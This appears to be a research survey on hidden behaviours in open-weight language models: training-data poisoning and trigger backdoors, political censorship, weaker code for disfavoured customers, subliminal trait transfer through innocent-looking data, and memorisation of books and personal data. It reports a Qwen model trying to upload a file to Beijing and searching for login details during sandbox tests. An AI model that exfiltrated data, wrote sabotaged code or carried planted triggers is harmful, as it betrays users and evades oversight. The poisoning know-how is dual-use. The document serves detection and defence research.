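In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 documents were enough to poison a model trained on 260 billion tokens. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models hard to poison. For a model of this size, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiments.

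The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. Half of them had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights and trained on the usual amount of text, about 20 tokens per weight. The other half had 600 million or 2 billion weights and trained on half or double that amount, to separate the effect of model size from that of dataset size. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data and trained three models with each set-up.

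The planted behaviour was a harmless one, in which the model was meant to produce gibberish when it saw a certain phrase. The team compared the perplexity of the model's text with and without the phrase. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable, and a rise of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

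These 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked equally well on both, although the percentage was about 20 times smaller for the largest model. A plausible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the dilution.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. In the first, they resumed training Pythia, a fully open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. In the second, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly weakened the attack. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests,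 and it did about as well on standard tests as a model fine-tuned without poison, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the backdoor.

It is less clear what this means for the models people download. The largest model in the study had 13 billion weights, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has over 200 times as many. Producing gibberish is also easy to learn, and Souly and colleagues don't know whether a more complicated behaviour, such as sabotaging an agent's work in certain situations, would take more examples. They didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives a realistic post-training stage, though in the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They also inserted the poisoned documents directly into the data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters.

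It seems feasible for an attacker to get text into the training data. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of a typical open pretraining dataset, which is far more than 250 documents. Their study is good evidence that the size of a dataset offers little protection, but weaker evidence that anyone could plant a useful backdoor in a finished commercial model.

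### Political censorship

The best-documented undisclosed behaviour in released models is political censorship. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that the company Interpretic AI put 113 politically sensitive questions in Chinese to Qwen3.8-27B. Another language model classified 98 of the answers (86.7%) as censored, compared with 4 (3.5%) for a modified version of the model. Interpretic publishes the modified version, so it has an interest in showing a large difference between the two.

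Researchers who were not promoting a modified model have found similar results. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) compared 46 models from 28 laboratories on 32 sensitive questions about China and 32 matching questions about other subjects. The models that treated the two sets differently were mostly Chinese. In a separate part of the study, people read Chinese-language answers from four models and classified 94% of Qwen's as Communist Party propaganda.

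*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared seven families of models before and after post-training, and attributes geopolitical bias to the post-training. This is consistent with developers tuning their models to comply with Chinese law, which requires public AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Researchers can also find signs of the bias inside a model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity for alignment with the Chinese government in both a DeepSeek and a Qwen model.

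A model's answers can depend on who hosts it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics to several models. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed noticeably from those of the mostly Western comparison models, but the answers from a copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. Someone who tries a model through a host may therefore get a false impression of the weights they later download.

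A user who asks about Tiananmen Square can easily notice censorship. The same tuning would be a more serious problem if it also affected work unrelated to politics.

### Less secure code for some customers

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that this happens with DeepSeek-R1. The American security company ran the downloaded model itself, so no filter on DeepSeek's website could affect the result. It wrote 50 programming tasks and changed only the standing instructions. Of the 121 versions of these instructions, 120 named a customer, a place or both, and one named neither. The model attempted each task five times under each version, and another language model scored the code for security flaws.

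When no customer was named, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's code was vulnerable. A Western open model scored 16% in the same test, according to Lawfare, so DeepSeek-R1 was about as safe on ordinary requests. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. That is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

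The model refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45% of cases. Often it first planned the program in detail in its written reasoning, then replied only that it could not help. CrowdStrike was running the bare model, so this behaviour had to be in the weights.

The consulting firm Booz Allen, which does much of its work for the US government, ran a related test in 2026. Its report, *What's in America's Code?*, covers four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6. When the instructions mentioned a US federal agency, the vulnerability score of Qwen3-Coder's code rose by 130%. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 20% and 5%, Kimi K2.5's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%. The technical appendix gives no significance tests for these changes, and a 5% rise could easily be chance. Because the models refused so often, Booz Allen could score only 1,016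 of its 3,389 runs. According to the appendix's text, the Chinese models refused the tasks about China "in all cases", but no average refusal rate in its chart is above 80%.

The most careful of the three tests came from Hirundo, a company that modifies open-weight models for businesses. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes how Hirundo had Qwen3-Coder repeatedly build the same web service, with user accounts and storage for private text, changing only the customer's name. Hirundo built 190 apps for each customer, ran them and attacked them with ready-made exploits, so it counted working break-ins rather than relying on a judge's opinion. Its headline result is that an app for a US defence contractor was 19% more likely to be hackable than one for a Chinese defence contractor.

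That figure is relative too. The rates, which *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* takes from the same post, were 70% and 59%:

(70 − 59) / 59 ≈ 19%

The gap is 11 percentage points, and most of the apps for the Chinese contractor were also hackable. Nearly half of the apps for a Hong Kong democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone else's private text, compared with about a third of those for a neutral customer. Luria reports this as a 28% increase. Asking for secure code did not help. With that instruction, 74% of the apps for the US contractor were hackable, compared with 59% for neutral customers.

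| | CrowdStrike | Booz Allen | Luria (Hirundo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-Coder | Qwen3-Coder |
| Customers compared | Industrial control system in Tibet; none named | US federal agency; none named | US and Chinese defence contractors |
| Vulnerable code | 27.2% and 19% | Scores only | 70% and 59% |
| Relative increase | 43% | 130% | 19% |
| Scored by | An AI judge | Several methods | Working attacks |

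Hirundo sells a remedy for the problem it measured. It modified Qwen3-Coder to remove what it calls the model's Communist Party alignment, published the result as "Westernized", and reports that all three gaps disappeared. Its measurements may be accurate, but its commercial interest makes independent confirmation valuable, and there was none by November 1.

No one has fully repeated CrowdStrike's test. Booz Allen used similar instructions but a later DeepSeek model. In the closest thing to a replication, Booz Allen and Hirundo both tested Qwen3-Coder and found that it wrote weaker code for American customers, though they used different tasks and scoring.

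### Sabotage, side effect or chance

Chance could account for some of the headline figures. CrowdStrike had 250 answers for each version of the instructions, so the 27.2% figure for Tibet represents 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 when no customer was named. Even if the customer made no difference, two sets of 250 would differ by that much about one time in thirty. Across 120 versions, chance alone should produce three or four gaps of this size, in one direction or the other. The overall pattern is more convincing than the Tibet figure alone, because CrowdStrike reports significant drops in security for mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, all sensitive subjects in China. Its AI judge agreed with a human on 91% of a sample of 85 answers. Errors at that rate would create a false gap only if the judge made more of them for some customers than for others.

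If all 190 apps for each customer are counted, a gap as large as Hirundo's main one would also arise by chance about one time in forty. That is decent evidence of a gap on this one task. But Hirundo chose the task because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of 11, so the gap on a typical task is probably smaller. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* shows how small trials can mislead. With eight questions per model, models from many laboratories, including some outside China, seemed to discriminate on Chinese politics, but with 32 questions the effect was concentrated in Chinese models.

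If the gaps are real, they may be a side effect of political tuning. CrowdStrike favours this explanation and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. It suggests that the model learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this affected its work in general. This would have a precedent in emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations.

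A detail in the first reports of CrowdStrike's work supports this. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) lists the Islamic State among the groups that received worse code, alongside Falun Gong, Tibet and Taiwan. Many governments besides Beijing oppose the Islamic State. A model that comes close to refusing a request because the customer seems suspicious might well write worse code for that customer, which would explain the results for the Islamic State as well as the other three.

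Hirundo's modified model provides a more direct test of whether political tuning causes the gaps. If it does, removing the tuning should close them, and none of the three gaps was statistically significant after the modification. But with 190 apps per customer, a gap usually has to reach about 10 points to count as significant, so a smaller one could have remained. In another comparison, the modified model still wrote significantly weaker code for the US contractor than for a neutral customer. Hirundo thinks the model was now reacting to the type of organisation rather than the country. If so, part of the original gap between the US contractor and neutral customers may have had nothing to do with China. It would also help to test whether making the model forget something unrelated closes the gaps just as well, because in the UK AI Security Institute's work on GLM-5, steering vectors made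 from irrelevant material changed the model's behaviour as much as the relevant ones did.

Deliberate sabotage fits the evidence less well. A saboteur would presumably want a reliable flaw that only they could exploit. The testers found common mistakes that any attacker could exploit, and the model also made them for Chinese and neutral customers. Still, a saboteur could easily deny causing a slight rise in ordinary mistakes, and nobody outside Alibaba and DeepSeek can inspect the training data to rule out sabotage. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, an appendix to Hirundo's own post says the study cannot show whether anyone put the gap there on purpose.

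### An attempted upload to Beijing

In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported behaviour that looked more like spying. Its *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes a test of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in a sandbox, a closed environment with no internet access. The task was to write a rule for detecting malware downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, then tried to send a file to a storage server in Beijing. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* that people had downloaded the model more than three million times.

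The file that Cohere says Qwen3.8 tried to upload contained only a short placeholder text. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), such attempts occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 of Cohere's calls to the model, and a second run of the same prompt produced a normal answer. Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026) reports that the storage address did not exist. That makes espionage by Alibaba less likely, but somebody else could register the address and collect whatever arrives.

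Cohere does not know whether the behaviour was deliberate. Outside researchers think it is probably left over from reinforcement learning. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади*, explains that developers train agents in thousands of simulated computer environments, and that if Alibaba's environments routinely saved files to its own cloud, the model could have learned to do the same. Ivan Zhang, Cohere's co-founder, said its own models had also picked up odd habits in training. Cohere sells privately hosted AI that competes with free models like Qwen. Alibaba had not answered press enquiries in the days after the report.

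Cohere then gave the model the beginning of a network command and let it continue. Cohere interpreted 23 to 36% of the responses as searches for login details. Critics objected that this test steered the model towards the behaviour. They have a point, since the test doesn't show how often the model would search for login details without being given the start of a command.

Whatever the cause, a user would have had little chance of finding this behaviour in advance. If it occurs once in 100,000 calls, a user would need about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Blocking the model's internet access is much easier, and it worked in Cohere's sandbox.

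### What US government testers found

CAISI has tested DeepSeek's model and GLM-5.2 for a more common weakness, obeying an attacker's hidden instructions. Its 2025 evaluation found DeepSeek's model 12 times more susceptible than the American models it compared. VentureBeat attributes this result to NIST, the agency that houses CAISI. The ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because it could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. CAISI is also part of a government competing with China in AI, which may affect what it tests.

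This kind of weakness can arise without anyone intending it. DeepSeek may simply have done less training against such attacks. The weakness also doesn't depend on a political trigger, so it can affect any user who lets the model read email or web pages. For most people it is probably a bigger danger than the code that varies by customer.

### Has anyone shown a deliberate backdoor?

None of these investigations has shown a deliberate backdoor in a major developer's open-weight release. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause of what it saw, and Cohere says much the same. Booz Allen states that the models wrote code with exploitable flaws but "did not generate backdoors". Luria calls the earlier findings "backdoors" and compares the models to sleeper agents, but Hirundo measured a difference in rates, which is not evidence that anyone planned it.

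Political censorship comes closest to meeting the definition of a backdoor. Developers appear to have trained it in on purpose, and it occurs only on certain subjects. But most of those subjects are easy to guess, while a backdoor in the usual sense depends on a condition the user doesn't know about.

To prove intent, an investigator would need evidence such as the poisoned training examples, an instruction from the developer or testimony from a witness. A sufficiently odd trigger might also be enough. If a meaningless string of 20 characters made a model drop its safeguards every time, that would be hard to explain as an accident.

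The lack of a proven case is only mildly reassuring, because the tests of code and censorship looked for effects of Chinese politics that researchers had guessed in advance. CrowdStrike acknowledges that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate. Testing this way would not find a hidden behaviour triggered by a meaningless string, because nobody would guess the string.

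## Can a model acquire a trait from data that never mentions it?

Some hidden behaviours may come from training data that looks innocent. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues first reported subliminal learning, in which such data passes a trait from a teacher model to a student model trained on it. Later experiments show that the effect is real but often fragile, and they mostly tested simple traits, such as a liking for an animal. Still, it means that someone could read all of a model's training data and not find out why the model behaves as it does.

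### How a list of numbers can pass on a favourite animal

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the basic experiment with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with about 7 billion weights. They gave the teacher a system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's message, saying that it loved a certain animal. Then they asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers and kept 10,000 replies that contained only numbers and separators. They used LoRA to fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the same model, on these replies without the instruction about the animal. Finally, they asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

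The word "wolf" appeared in 8.9% of the student model's answers before training, and in 50.4% after training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, using a LoRA add-on of rank 32. If anything, the second figure is an undercount, because such students often named the wolverine instead.

The result depended heavily on the rank of the add-on. At rank 2, 1.0% of answers named a wolf, compared with 10.3% at rank 512, which was close to the starting rate. The effect disappeared when the team trained all the model's weights instead of an add-on.

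The system prompt mattered just as much. The team had trained and tested the student with Qwen's default prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen. When tested with an empty prompt instead, the same rank-32 student named a wolf in only 12.9% of answers. With a prompt identifying it as ChatGPT, it did so in 19.9%, but most of that was probably due to the prompt itself, since even the rank-2 student reached 16.8% with it. When the team used the ChatGPT prompt in training as well, up to 97.9% of answers named a wolf, and under 1% did when they switched back to Qwen's prompt. The trait therefore works rather like a backdoor triggered by the system prompt, and a user who tested the model with a different prompt would miss it.

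### Why the numbers carry a signal

The same weights help calculate everything a model writes, so an instruction to love wolves also slightly changes which numbers it writes. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed that the frequencies of these numbers can be enough to pass on much of the preference. They counted how often a biased teacher began its replies with each number, then built fake replies by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In the Pythia models, students trained on these randomly ordered numbers still acquired 40 to 92% as much of the preference as students trained on the real ones. In OLMo, another fully open family, they acquired only 5 to 36% as much, so the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt probably matters more there.

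*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) summarises several more detailed explanations. Some researchers think that certain words and numbers are entangled, so making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely. Others think the signal lies in the rare positions where teachers with different favourites would write different numbers, because hiding those positions from the student mostly removes the effect. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the instruction acts like a steering vector, a pattern added to the teacher's internal activity, and the student learns to add a similar pattern to its own. These explanations are compatible, since such a pattern would change the teacher's numbers more in some positions than in others.

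There is also a mathematical reason why it helps if the teacher and student start from the same weights. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, build on a theorem from the original work, which runs roughly as follows. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has θ + δ, where δ is a small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jδ, where J records how much each output changes when each weight changes. A small training step towards the teacher's output moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this movement and δ is

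δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η|Jδ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so a single small step of imitating the teacher on any subject, even lists of numbers, never moves the student away from the teacher and usually moves it closer. The theorem covers only that one step and doesn't guarantee that the student will move far enough to show the trait.

A student may also pick up a topic from its teacher without picking up the teacher's attitude to it. Amjith and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-VL-8B on numbers from teachers that loved cats and from teachers that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, students of cat-loving teachers named a cat in 42% of answers and students of cat-hating teachers in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. But when the teachers hated owls or the colour crimson, their students almost never named these as favourites.

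### Does it need LoRA, or the same model?

Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of LoRA. Feng, Springer and colleagues disagree in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). A low-rank add-on needs a higher learning rate (larger training steps), and when they tuned the rate separately for each rank, low ranks passed on the preference best. With 25,800 examples from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named a cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Full fine-tuning could also pass on the preference, but it needed far more data.

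Feng and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on how tightly training constrains the student. A love of cats is a simple explanation for thousands of small oddities in the numbers. A student that can change very little may have to fit the numbers by acquiring that preference, while a student that can change every weight can fit them in other ways. This would explain why penalties on large weight changes made rank-256 students acquire the preference too, and why new examples helped more than repeating old ones. For each set-up, they report the learning rate that gave the strongest effect, so their percentages show what is possible rather than what is usual.

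Tang and colleagues tested whether the teacher and student have to be the same model. They mostly used Pythia models with 160 million weights, which come in versions that differ in their random starting weights or in the order of their training data. They fine-tuned each teacher to favour an animal, trained students on numbers the teachers generated, and measured how likely each student was to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal species is the" with that animal. They trained control students on numbers from a model with no added preference. They counted a run as a success only if the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did.

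| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The median gains include only successful runs. When the models differed in both respects, 81% of runs were unsuccessful, so the median of 0.8 points overstates the gain from a typical run. Chance can't explain the 5,010 successes. When Tang and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which students counted as controls, 95% of the shuffles gave no more than 586. A few gains were large, up to 61.1 points, but the strongest results between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the student's general language ability declined.

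The OLMo results are more worrying because the training barely affected language ability. When the teacher and student were OLMo models with different starting weights and training datasets, 37% of runs succeeded, with a median gain of 2.5 points. When the same model was both teacher and student, 86% succeeded, with a median gain of 9.6 points.

Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they fully fine-tuned Pythia-160M, which seems to contradict what Nief and colleagues saw in Qwen. Model size may explain much of the difference. Full fine-tuning of Pythia-160M changes about 160 million numbers, roughly as many as a rank-64 add-on to Qwen2.5-7B contains. At rank 64, the wolf students still named a wolf in 46.3% of answers. Full fine-tuning of Qwen changes more than 40 times as many numbers, and if Feng and colleagues are right about constraint, 10,000 examples would be far too few to constrain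 that many.

Differences in training and testing methods probably explain some of the disagreement too. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned their teacher models to have the preference, and they measured the probability of the animal's name directly instead of counting how often it appeared in sampled answers. This let them detect gains of less than a percentage point, which Nief and colleagues could easily have missed. Neither team tried the other's full set-up, so it is hard to tell how much each difference contributed.

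Subliminal learning doesn't require LoRA or a shared starting model, but both make it much easier to produce. Hobbyists often use both. Anyone who uses LoRA to fine-tune a Qwen model on text that the same model wrote has close to ideal conditions for it.

Traits can also pass more reliably between different models if the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, a common form of distillation, rather than from finished text. When Tang and colleagues tried this, a liking for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. But the teacher's probabilities include one for the word "bear", so the trait is less hidden than it is in a list of numbers. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names from the calculation greatly reduced the transfer, and almost eliminated it between Pythia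 models of different sizes in the one direction tested.

### Ordinary text and existing examples

Few developers train chatbots on random numbers, but ordinary text can also carry traits. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that positive feelings about Catholicism, the UK, New York City, Stalin and Ronald Reagan passed between different model families through normal-looking text. Feng and colleagues tested a similar method, in which the teacher answers everyday requests and an AI judge filters out answers that hint at the teacher's preference. They cite later work showing that people and AI judges can often identify the preference from the remaining answers. This data therefore does contain hints of the trait that the filter missed, which may be why the trait can cross between model families.

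A trait can also come from examples that nobody wrote for the purpose. Developers often train models on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a better answer A and a worse answer B. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, used a method that scores each existing pair:

w = [log P(A | prompt, s) − log P(B | prompt, s)] − [log P(A | prompt) − log P(B | prompt)]

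Hu and colleagues scored 740,000 pairs of answers by how much a system prompt demanding extreme sycophancy raised a model's probability of giving one answer over the other. They kept 25,000 high-scoring pairs. Five models trained on these pairs became more sycophantic, including four unrelated to the model used for scoring. The method also worked with a prompt describing an evil AI that wants to harm humans.

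Every pair in such a dataset is genuine, so checking the pairs for fakes would find nothing. The trait comes from the choice of which pairs to keep, which the finished dataset does not record.

### Learning from a judge's scores

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained the student only on text it wrote itself, with none from a teacher. They used reinforcement learning, in which the grader is often another AI model, called the judge. The students were small Llama and Qwen models that wrote lists of made-up words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the same model that had been given a preference for one animal, and it scored each list by how likely it would have been to write that list itself.

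Kim and Choi trained each student alongside a twin whose judge preferred a different animal, and compared the twins after 80 steps. Two of the 48 combinations of model, judge, type of list and animals failed a check before training. Of the other 46, 17 showed statistically reliable transfer. In two combinations, they also removed only the part of the score on which the judges disagreed, and the transfer disappeared, which is good evidence that this part of the score carried the trait.

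These effects are small: a medium-sized one changed the relative odds of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the students' actual answers shifted in only two combinations. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges of the other model family or from larger judges with 8 billion weights. When they used judges that liked rude or harsh answers, some Qwen students shifted towards those styles, by up to about one percentage point on questions about their own style. But one student trained with a judge that liked rude answers had shifted its preference away from rudeness by the end of training. Scoring a list by its probability is more sensitive than asking a judge for a score out of ten, although in two combinations the trait still transferred when Kim and Choi kept only the order of the scores.

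### Finding the hidden signal

Although reading the numbers doesn't reveal the trait, calculation sometimes can. Hu and colleagues work backwards from the data to the teacher's instruction. They look for the system prompt s that would have made the original model most likely to write the replies, which means minimising

−Σ log P(reply | request, s)

With enough unfiltered data, the prompt s that best fits the data should in theory be the teacher's own, because any other prompt would normally give at least slightly different probabilities. Because nobody can try every possible prompt, the SALVE method tunes a block of numbers that takes the place of the prompt's words, has the model put those numbers into words, and keeps the sentences that fit the data best.

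On data from teacher models that preferred cats, dogs, eagles or owls, SALVE produced a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, while seven standard prompt-search methods never did. SALVE often succeeded even when a student trained on the same data acquired no preference. Llama models, for instance, hardly responded to the usual training until researchers added 16 random tokens to their system prompt. A developer therefore can't show that a dataset is clean by training one student on it and finding nothing.

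Researchers had deliberately built all these datasets to carry a trait. In real data with several traits, a single recovered prompt might describe only the most obvious one. SALVE's prompts also contain invented details, and one recovered from the sycophancy data included an unrelated complaint about carbohydrates. But on randomly chosen preference pairs, SALVE almost always returned something generic, so it doesn't seem to raise many false alarms.

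Egan and colleagues' method, STIFLE, fine-tunes the same model separately on several datasets from the same teacher and records how the weights change each time. The skills the model learns differ from task to task, but the teacher's trait should appear in every set of changes to about the same degree. STIFLE therefore looks for a direction of change with a high average and a low variance across the datasets.

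The researchers tried this on ten tasks, including lists of colours, maths problems and news summaries. Removing the direction they found suppressed the animal preference with little effect on the tasks they scored. Exaggerating it made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, from which an investigator could identify the trait. They tested only Qwen2.5-7B with rank-8 add-ons, and transfer was uneven. When trained on news summaries, the model picked up a liking for whales almost every time but never a liking for giraffes.

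Amjith and colleagues can often identify the trait a model has acquired without seeing any of the training data. They compare a LoRA add-on with the model's internal representation of each of 12,688 English words. The teacher's trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students, and for the other six only a closely related word, such as "kitten" for "cat", ranked higher. This is useful to someone who downloads an add-on, since the add-on is exactly the change that training made. With a finished model, the user also needs the version from before the training to find that change.

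### What the training data leaves out

Unlike data poisoning, subliminal learning may not be traceable to particular examples, because each list of numbers is harmless and the signal appears only across thousands of them. An investigator who has the data may therefore also need to know which model wrote it, what instructions that model had, how the developer chose the examples and which judge scored the student. SALVE can recover some of this in simple cases, but it gives a likely description of the trait, not a history of how the student acquired it.

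Even a full description of the teacher may not fully explain the student's traits. Tang and colleagues trained some teachers on documents that mentioned the popularity of bears near the start, and others on documents that mentioned it near the end. The teachers became about equally biased, but those trained on the early mentions passed on much less of the preference to their students. A complete explanation of the student might therefore require the teacher's training data, which even the developer of a fully open model may not have if the teacher was another company's model.

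How much this matters depends on which traits can spread this way. Most of the tested traits are a liking for an animal, a tree or a colour. Sycophancy and a wish to harm people are more serious, but they too are easy to state in a short sentence. Amjith and colleagues cite other work in which backdoors and a simple learned skill transferred. None of the experiments described here tried to pass on anything as specific as writing weaker code for certain customers. Egan and colleagues leave traits that appear only under certain conditions to future work, so it is unclear whether STIFLE would find a backdoor.

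## What text and personal data do the weights store?

Models store some of their training text almost word for word, including whole novels and real people's email addresses. Users can only check for text they already have, by comparing it with what the model produces, so they cannot list everything a model has stored. European courts disagree about whether a model trained on copyrighted works is itself an illegal copy.

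### Measuring memorisation

Extraction means getting memorised text out of a model by prompting it. The standard test gives the model 50 tokens of training text and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. In the simplest version, the model always picks the most likely next token, so the result is yes or no.

A more informative version calculates how likely the model is to write the passage when it picks tokens at random, as models usually do. That is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

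p(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Suppose the next four tokens of a passage have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.99, each calculated given the correct preceding text. Their product is about 0.68, so the model would write all four about two times in three. If a passage had 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the model would write it about once in 200 attempts. At 0.5 per token, it would do so about once in a quadrillion. A long exact match is therefore unlikely unless almost every token has a probability close to 1, which rarely happens with text the model hasn't memorised.

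*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 1 13B, an early Meta model, had a 14.3% chance of continuing one passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly. Picking the most likely token each time produced a slightly different text, so the yes-or-no test, which checks only whether that output is an exact match, would have missed the memorisation. The chance of producing the exact text, that slightly different version or one other near-copy was about 36%.

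Anyone with the weights can calculate the probability that the model would reproduce a passage exactly, without generating any text. They run the whole passage through the model once and read off the probability it gave to each actual next token. This works even for probabilities far too small to detect by sampling. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, obtained long passages of books from closed models too, but had only the replies to work from because the services did not provide token probabilities.

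### Books in open-weight models

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They picked half the books at random and chose the rest to include popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. They tested a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book. A passage counted as extractable if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of continuing it exactly, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

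Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, with some striking exceptions. The table shows how much of two novels each of three models could reproduce in 50-token pieces, at different minimum probabilities. All three were trained on Books3.

| Model | First *Harry Potter* novel, at least 1% | First *Harry Potter* novel, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
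| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Only about 0.6% of random Books3 passages were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, yet it had memorised nearly all of *1984*, so a low average does not rule out extensive memorisation of particular books. About 49% of *The Alchemist* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 4% from a DeepSeek model and 6% from a Qwen model, both of similar size.

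The team also had Llama 3.1 70B write out nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* novel from its opening few words, supplying only the chapter headings along the way. These results can't be due to luck. When the researchers tested a novel published after the model was trained, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations reached a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, which is a trillion times below their threshold.

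These were all base models, which have not had post-training. Post-training mostly hides memorised text without removing it. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that the chat version of Llama 3.1 405B reproduced far less of the tested books than the base version. Fine-tuning the chat version on novels by an unrelated author brought most of the text back. A company that fine-tunes a model on fiction to make a writing assistant could therefore cause it to reproduce books that were not in the fine-tuning data.

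Liu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3.1 and two closed models, and report that fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, counting matches as short as five words. In their tests on authors who were not in the fine-tuning data, 77% of the matched text came from runs of five to nine words, but some runs were over 460 words long, which is clearly memorisation. DeepSeek-V3.1, from 2025, is the newest open-weight model in any of these studies, so it is unclear how much the leading models of late 2026 have stored.

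In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much short matches can overstate memorisation. They prompted OLMo 2 32B with passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data and from articles dated after its training ended. The model produced the correct next 10 tokens for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones, which it could not have memorised, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was predictable text. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

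### Personal data

Models can also memorise details about private people. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes giving GPT-J-6B, an older open-weight model, a blank email header 5,000 times. Over three runs, the replies contained an average of 374 different email addresses from its training data. The researchers could confirm this because they had the training emails, from the energy company Enron.

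Models also make up realistic email addresses, so a user without the training data can't easily tell whether a name and email address in a reply are memorised or invented. If the original page is taken off the web, every downloaded copy of the model still keeps whatever it memorised from that page.

### Why a user cannot list what is stored

A user can calculate the probability of a passage only if they already have the passage. An author can test a model for their own novel, and a hospital can test it for its own records. Nobody can test every possible passage, because even a small vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10²²⁵ passages of 50 tokens.

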